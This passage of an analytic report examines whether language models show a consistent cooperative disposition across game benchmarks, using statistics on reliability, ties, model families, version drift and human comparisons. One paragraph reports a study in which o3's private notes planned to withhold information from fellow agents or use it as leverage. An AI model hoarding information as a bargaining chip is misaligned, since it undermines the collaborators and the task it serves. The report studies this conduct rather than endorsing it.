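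High reliability shows only that scores repeat under the same prompt and software, so a default move that appears in every run would look perfectly reliable. This result also applies only to suites with enough runs. GovSim has five runs per story, so the survival rate of a model that survives half the time has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. In the 38-game battery, the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once. Their average rates over many trials may be stable even if their rates in individual games are not.

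### Ties and narrow ranges

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose each model's cooperation rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 400 / (400 + 25), or 0.94. If their standard deviation is only 5 points, the reliability falls to 25 / (25 + 25), or 0.5.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers. Their scores fell within 13.5 percentage points on one benchmark but spread over 60.4 on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the first and 19th on the second. The narrow range on the first benchmark makes such differences in rank more likely, although the study also attributes them to the benchmarks measuring different things.

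Exact ties are a more extreme case. If five of six models always defect and one sometimes cooperates, the ranking only separates that one model from the other five. If a second suite has no ties, rho between the two suites depends only on where the second suite ranks that model.

| Exception's rank on the second suite | Rho |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −0.39 |
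| 6 | −0.65 |

Each of these values would occur by chance one time in six, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.33. The one-shot dilemmas in CoopEval come close to this situation because only GPT-4o cooperated at more than a negligible rate.

Standard software can also give misleading results when scores are tied. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* found that when variables took only a few values, MATLAB's built-in variance estimate differed considerably from estimates based on resampling the data. A safer test is to shuffle the scores many times, ties included, and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the original.

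When every model ties, there is no ranking. Pechon-Elkins and Chun included a game in which two players tried to say the same word. The rules always gave both players the same score, so no model could beat another and all the models received equal ratings. In the first version of their study, they instead concluded that the game was trivially easy for current models.

Large gaps between models can instead raise the correlation. Suppose two suites rank the same four of eight models as the most cooperative, but order the models within each group of four at random. Their rho will average 0.76, above the threshold of 0.738 for eight models. The rho of 0.88 between Li and Shirado's two dilemmas came from two such groups.

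### Models from the same family

Significance tests assume that each model is an independent case, but models from one developer often share training data, methods or even weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The 41 models tested by Kumar and colleagues come from only 12 families. Ten of them are versions of Qwen3, and several of these use the same weights with thinking switched on or off. Family also affected the scores. After accounting for size and other factors, the Gemma 4 models were about 0.14 closer to the social optimum than the average family, on a scale from 0 to 1.

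Near-duplicate models can make weak evidence look significant. Suppose two suites rank four unrelated models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Rho is 0.8, and a value at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. If we add a near-copy of each model that ranks directly below the original on both suites, rho for the eight entries is 0.81. That passes the significance threshold of 0.738, although the copies add almost no new information.

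The 25 models in the 38-game battery come from seven companies. If all of a company's models behaved identically, the battery would contain only seven independent cases, and the threshold would be 0.786 instead of 0.400. The appropriate threshold is between the two, and probably closer to 0.400 for cooperation rates, because more than half of the variation in those rates is between models from the same company. Averaging by company avoids counting related models separately, but leaves so few cases that one company can decide the result, as Meta did in the comparison of cooperation and trust.

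Researchers can instead shuffle whole model families when they test for significance, or check whether the correlation holds after removing each family in turn. Removing one model at a time is a weaker check, because other models from its family stay in the sample.

### Different models under the same name

Two suites may also appear to share a model when they tested different versions of it. In the first version of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that DeepSeek V3 bluffed on 52 percent of low draws and its successor, V3.2, on 29 percent. The figure for V3.2 comes from software they later corrected, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if updates can change behavior this much, two suites that test "DeepSeek V3" a few months apart may not be testing the same model.

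One mismatched model can greatly lower the rank correlation between two suites when few models are compared. Suppose two suites would rank six models identically, but an update moves the top model to last place on the second suite. Rho falls from 1 to 0.14. With 25 models, the same change lowers it only to 0.77. Running a suite repeatedly on one version of the model won't reveal the problem, because each version may give stable scores.

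Publishing the exact version and test date lets other teams find such mismatches, but they can't always repeat the test. By the time Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their study, two of its seven models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had been retired. Both were among the four models with valid data in the bluffing and clue games, so nobody can now run more games with all four.

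## Is there a general cooperative disposition behind the scores?

If models had one general cooperative disposition, they would rank in roughly the same order on every benchmark where cooperating means giving something up. So far they do so only sometimes. Such a disposition could still exist, because small samples and noisy scores would hide some of the agreement. But general ability, the developer's training, several separate dispositions, and habits tied to particular games could also each explain part of the pattern, and these explanations predict different things.

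### General ability

If cooperation scores mostly measured ability, models that do well on other benchmarks should cooperate more in games where players who plan ahead benefit from cooperating, and less in single-round dilemmas.

The result most often quoted against a general cooperative disposition comes from Yadav and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.08 between models' chatbot ratings and their output in the information-sharing task. With eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.74 (calculated for this report), so the correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. Output here means tasks completed, which depends on competence as well as helping.

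Yadav and colleagues' separate tests of competence and helping are more informative. OpenAI's o3 scored 95 percent on competence and 15 percent on helping, so lack of skill doesn't explain its low helping score. Each copy of a model also wrote private notes before acting. The researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. They found such plans in 39.3 percent of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. A model's notes may rationalize a choice instead of causing it, but o3's notes match its behavior.

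Kumar and colleagues found that larger models played closer to the social optimum, which seems to favor ability as the explanation. A tenfold increase in size brought a model 0.058 closer on their scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.099. But the same regression included each model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and among models of the same size, those with higher scores weren't measurably more cooperative. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with play 0.011 farther from the optimum, with an interval from 0.050 closer to 0.073 farther. That interval is too wide to rule out a benefit nearly as large as that of a tenfold increase in size. Some of the size effect may also come from the coordination games, where understanding the rules is enough to do well and no player has to give anything up.

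The results of the 38-game battery are another reason to doubt that ability explains everything. The models' cooperation rates differed widely, but the most expensive model did not play detectably better than the cheapest in the coordination and strategy games, despite costing about 30 times as much per trial.

Ability affects scores in some suites, such as GovSim and GAMA-Bench, which give higher scores to play that is closer to a calculated best strategy. It explains much less of the scores in suites that measure willingness to give something up.

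### The developer's training

After a model learns from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further to behave in particular ways. If this further training determined how cooperative a model is, models from the same company should resemble one another across games, and also across generations if the company's methods stay similar.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* makes the strongest claim of this kind, that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does. The table it cites lists each company's averages and ranges but doesn't compare the developer's influence with that of the other three factors.

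The published rates allow a partial check, using shares calculated for this report. Differences between the seven companies account for 40 percent of the variation in cooperation among the 25 models, with or without the earlier correction for different opponents. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average, and for 40 percent or more about one time in eight. Without Anthropic's six models, the companies account for only 11 percent, less than the 28 percent expected by chance. This is evidence that Anthropic's models are distinctive, but it provides hardly any support for a general developer effect.

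An analysis of the models' written reasoning suggests the same thing. The paper compared the vocabulary of 41,520 reasoning texts and scored each model from −1 to 1. A positive score means that a model's texts are closer to those of its own company's models than to those of other companies' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, while the score for all companies together was 0.001. But the scores measure only wording, and Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperate much less often than its larger models even though their texts cluster together.

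Cooperation rates have also changed a lot from one generation to the next, as the battery's results show when grouped by product line.

| Series | Earlier model (%) | Next (%) | Latest tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3 | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5 | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1 | | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7 | GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
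| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3 | Gemini 2.5: 28.5 | Gemini 3: 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2 | | Gemini 3.1: 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0 | | Claude 4.6: 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4 | | Claude 4.6: 71.5 |

The paper highlights a fall in cooperation from 50.3 to 1.5 percent at OpenAI and a rise from 8.3 to 56.8 percent at Google. The OpenAI comparison is between a Mini and a Nano, which differ in size as well as generation. Among OpenAI models of similar size, cooperation still falls steeply for the small models but shows no steady trend for the large ones. At Google, cooperation rises only in the Flash series, and the newest Pro model cooperates less than the one before.

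The paper also mistakenly warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Defection rises from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, which is less than double. The factor of 33 is the drop in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Other suites support the OpenAI trend better than the Google one. GPT-5 Mini had a higher win rating than GPT-4o Mini in the promises game, which suggests it defected more, and it helped less than GPT-4.1 Mini when helping was free. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least cooperative Gemini in the battery, but it had a lower win rating than Gemini 2.5 Flash and cooperated almost every time in Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas.

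Kumar and colleagues found a similar change between generations of Google's open models. After accounting for model size and other factors, Gemma 3 was about average and Gemma 4 was 0.138 closer to the optimum. That gap is more than twice the effect of a tenfold increase in model size, although the intervals for the two families overlap.

Each model could still have its own cooperative disposition despite this drift, because the drift is between different models, such as GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. But it does undermine any attempt to predict a model's cooperation from its maker. The paper suggests that Anthropic's models are consistent because of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with a written set of principles, though it notes that its data can't show the cause. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model by different methods and run them all on several suites.

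### Are the games interchangeable?

If a single disposition explains the scores, any cooperation game could replace any other as a test. If there are several dispositions, a game could replace only similar games, and if models' habits are specific to each game, no game could replace another.

The published batteries support different answers. Li and Shirado's results fit separate dispositions for different families of games, while the disagreement between the results of two social dilemmas in GAMA-Bench better fits habits tied to single games. But such habits don't explain why GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any of the battery's ten cooperation games.

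Kumar and colleagues also asked whether game scores predict teamwork. In each run, agents that all ran on the same model analyzed a made-up scientific dataset and wrote a report. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on the data, the modeling, the evaluation and the writing, and paid for every message from a shared budget of between 50 cents and 10 dollars. Another language model graded the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality and completeness, on scales that run from 0 to 1 in the analysis. A regression predicted the grades from the six game scores, three ability benchmarks, model size and whether the model was a reasoning version.

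The table covers the four games in which the most cooperative choice is at one end of the scale. It shows how much a grade changes when a model plays one standard deviation more cooperatively. The published signs are reversed for the two commons games because cooperating in them means taking less.

| Game and cooperative choice | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: more effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
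| Public goods: more to the team pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Commons: taking less | +0.065 | −0.651 | −0.043 (unclear) |
| Commons with penalties: taking less | −0.020 | +0.520 | −0.311 |

Four of the eleven clear associations favor cooperative play, and seven go against it. The oddest pair is the two commons games, which differ only in whether players can penalize one another after taking tokens. The published coefficients for report quality are 0.651 for taking more in the game without penalties and −0.520 for taking more in the game with them.

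Kumar and colleagues conclude that the second game captures sensitivity to punishment, which would mean the two games measure different traits. Collinearity is at least as likely an explanation. Each coefficient estimates what happens when one score changes and all the others stay the same. If models that take a lot in one commons game also take a lot in the other, very few models will differ on one score and match on the other. The estimates then depend on those small differences, and the regression can produce two large coefficients with opposite signs that mostly cancel out.

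The study doesn't give the correlation between the two scores, so collinearity is an inference here, but the numbers fit it well. Taken alone, 0.651 would mean that one standard deviation of extra taking moves quality by about two-thirds of the whole scale, which is hard to believe. For a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games, the predicted change is only

0.651 − 0.520 = 0.131.

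Kumar and colleagues also refitted the regression in two stages, so that the report grades couldn't influence the estimated game scores. The coefficients shrank to 0.418 and −0.261, but their sum changed little, from 0.131 to 0.157. One would expect this if the data determine the combined effect fairly well but its split between the two games poorly.

The trait explanation has another problem. If two models take the same amount in the plain game but one takes less when penalties are possible, the regression predicts that this model will write higher-quality but much less complete reports than the other. It isn't obvious why sensitivity to punishment would have both effects.

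The published intervals for these estimates are too narrow. The regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions as separate cases, which gives the 0.651 estimate an interval of only 0.597 to 0.705. But the game scores vary only between the 41 models, which come from 12 families, and the regression uses eleven characteristics of those models to predict the grades.

Kumar and colleagues describe cooperative disposition as a distinct property that general ability can't explain. Their results suggest that how models play the games carries information that the ability benchmarks don't capture, but they don't show that this information reflects a single disposition. The unpublished rank correlations between the games would test that much more directly.

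A smaller analysis in the same study counted words in the agents' conversations that fit nine themes, some linked to cooperation, such as joint action or reciprocity, and others to self-interest. None of the themes had a statistically significant relationship with how close a model's play was to the optimum. This is only weak evidence against a general cooperative disposition, because counting words is a crude method.

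### The same question about people

Economists and psychologists have long debated whether people who cooperate in one game also cooperate in others. In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand introduced the term "cooperative phenotype" for the idea that people have a stable willingness, across games, to give something up to benefit others. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* later tested the idea on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found cooperation stable across settings and over time.

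Smaller studies mostly agree. In *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013) had the same people play two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game, a dictator game and a "faith game". They found strong consistency across the games, even though they left several months between any two so that people were less likely to repeat an earlier choice from memory. In *Personality predicts social preferences* (Brocklebank, 2011), 67 people played 12 games for real money and played them again two weeks later. Their choices correlated at 0.84 over time, which is a measure of reliability. The choices in the different games also reflected a single dimension of concern for other players' payoffs, which is closer to convergent validity.

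*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* put people in ten situations and found that generosity, trust and trustworthiness went together, but that willingness to punish uncooperative players wasn't part of this human trait. DeepSeek-R1 shows a similar separation, since it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's dilemmas but often paid to punish defectors.

A person can also have a trait and still make many inconsistent choices. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) measured how people responded to another player's move in two kinds of dilemma with matched incentives. A person's average level of cooperation in one task predicted their responses in the other, yet 28 percent of responses clearly reversed between the two. Mullett and colleagues still describe prosociality as a trait, much like risk aversion. By that standard, a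 few striking reversals between benchmarks wouldn't be enough to show that language models lack a cooperative disposition.

The human evidence is much weaker outside the games. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, brought the same participants into a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, participants rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven one-shot games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. As they left on the third day, they faced one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody. Their behavior in the games did not significantly explain either the good deeds they had reported or the help they gave outside the laboratory.

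Earlier studies of this kind had mixed results. In the list that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compiled, 7 found a relationship between a game and behavior in the field, 5 found none, and 14 found one for only some measures. They suspect that even these results overstate the connection, because journals are more likely to publish positive results and most of the studies paired one game with one behavior.

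People who play several games in one laboratory, like models tested in a single battery, face similar instructions, payments and ways of answering in each game. Under those conditions, people's choices tend to agree across games, but they agree much less when the setting changes. Language models' choices don't agree reliably even within a battery, so models look less consistent than people. This comparison is tentative because the model studies include tens of models at most, many from the same few companies.

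### A profile, or a stable rule

If agreement between suites really is low, a single cooperation score would be misleading, because a model's rank would depend on which games the score included. The simplest alternative is to report separate scores for situations such as one-shot sacrifice, repeated dilemmas, shared resources and free help. Someone choosing a model could then look at the score for the situation closest to their own. Separate scores work even if each kind of situation involves its own disposition, but they wouldn't show how a model behaves in a situation that nobody has tested.

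A model might also be consistent in a way that average scores hide. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that much of a person's stability lies in if-then patterns, meaning that the person reacts in a characteristic way to each kind of situation. Someone might be reliably warm with friends and cold with rivals. Their average warmth would hide this pattern and would change with how much time they spent with each group.

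In the 38-game battery, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro followed more similar rules for when to cooperate than their averages suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less often overall, but neither model ever cooperated in the known last round, and both almost never cooperated after a partner defected (0.4 and 2.8 percent of the time). Their rules weren't identical, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less often after a partner cooperated. The four larger Claude models also shared a rule, cooperating 89 to 93 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4 to 9 percent after a partner defected.

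The interventions that Yadav and colleagues tried could be read the same way. When they paid a bonus worth 10 percent of a task for each piece of information shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum, so its rule might be to share when it is paid to. But payment alone wouldn't explain why o3 also completed 83 percent more tasks, with no bonus, when the prompt spelled out what to do, including sending information to anyone who asked.

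The main danger of if-then explanations is that one can always add another "if". For example, GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated in the battery but seems to have cooperated most of the time in the promises game. One could say that its rule depends on whether the players can talk. But if every surprising result adds a condition, the rule becomes a list of games, and we can no longer distinguish the theory from the idea that models have a separate habit for each game. To count as a disposition, a rule estimated from one suite has to predict behavior in another suite that wasn't used to estimate it. Nobody has yet published such a test for the models compared here.

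### The best case for a general disposition

One could argue that most of these comparisons rely too heavily on single games to rule out a general cooperative disposition. A model's score in any one game depends on the game's story and payoffs and the model's quirks, as well as on how cooperative the model is. Averaging over many games partly cancels these other effects, just as a long exam measures a student better than one question does. Brocklebank's single dimension came from 12 games.

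The Spearman–Brown formula shows how strong this effect can be. If any two games have an average correlation of r, then two separate averages of k games each should correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The cooperation rates in the 38-game battery are averages over ten games, but most of the suites compared with them use only one or two. The next table shows what to expect for different values of r. The last column uses the correlation with a single new game to estimate how many of the 27 model pairs compared earlier would keep their order, assuming normally distributed scores. All the values were calculated for this report.

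| Average correlation between two games | Correlation between two ten-game averages | Correlation between a ten-game average and one new game | Expected pairs in the same order, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 15.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 16.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 18.9 |

The actual count of 15 is close to what either chance or a weak general disposition would produce, and is too rough to distinguish reliably between any of these rows. Weak agreement between a battery and a one-game suite is therefore poor evidence against a general disposition, and two broad batteries might still agree well.

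Some suites may also hide a disposition that exists, as CoopEval may do by telling every model to maximize its own points.

But averaging helps only if the games correlate positively, and the two dilemmas in GAMA-Bench didn't. Averaging can also strengthen a signal other than cooperation. If a model tends to pick large numbers, and most games in a battery count large numbers as cooperative, the average will mostly measure that habit.

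Someone could run a first test on the battery's public data by splitting its ten cooperation games into two sets of five, each with a mix of prisoner's dilemmas and group games, and correlating the models' averages on the two sets. If single games correlate at 0.2, the two sets should correlate at about 0.56. A much lower correlation would be evidence against a general disposition, since the shared prompts, software and opponents should make the scores more alike. A high correlation would be some evidence for one, but a second team would still have to find a similar ranking with its own games.

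Even then, the disposition might have limited practical use. If single games correlate with each other at 0.2, the ten-game average correlates at only 0.38 with a new game. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would probably learn more from a test that closely resembles that job.
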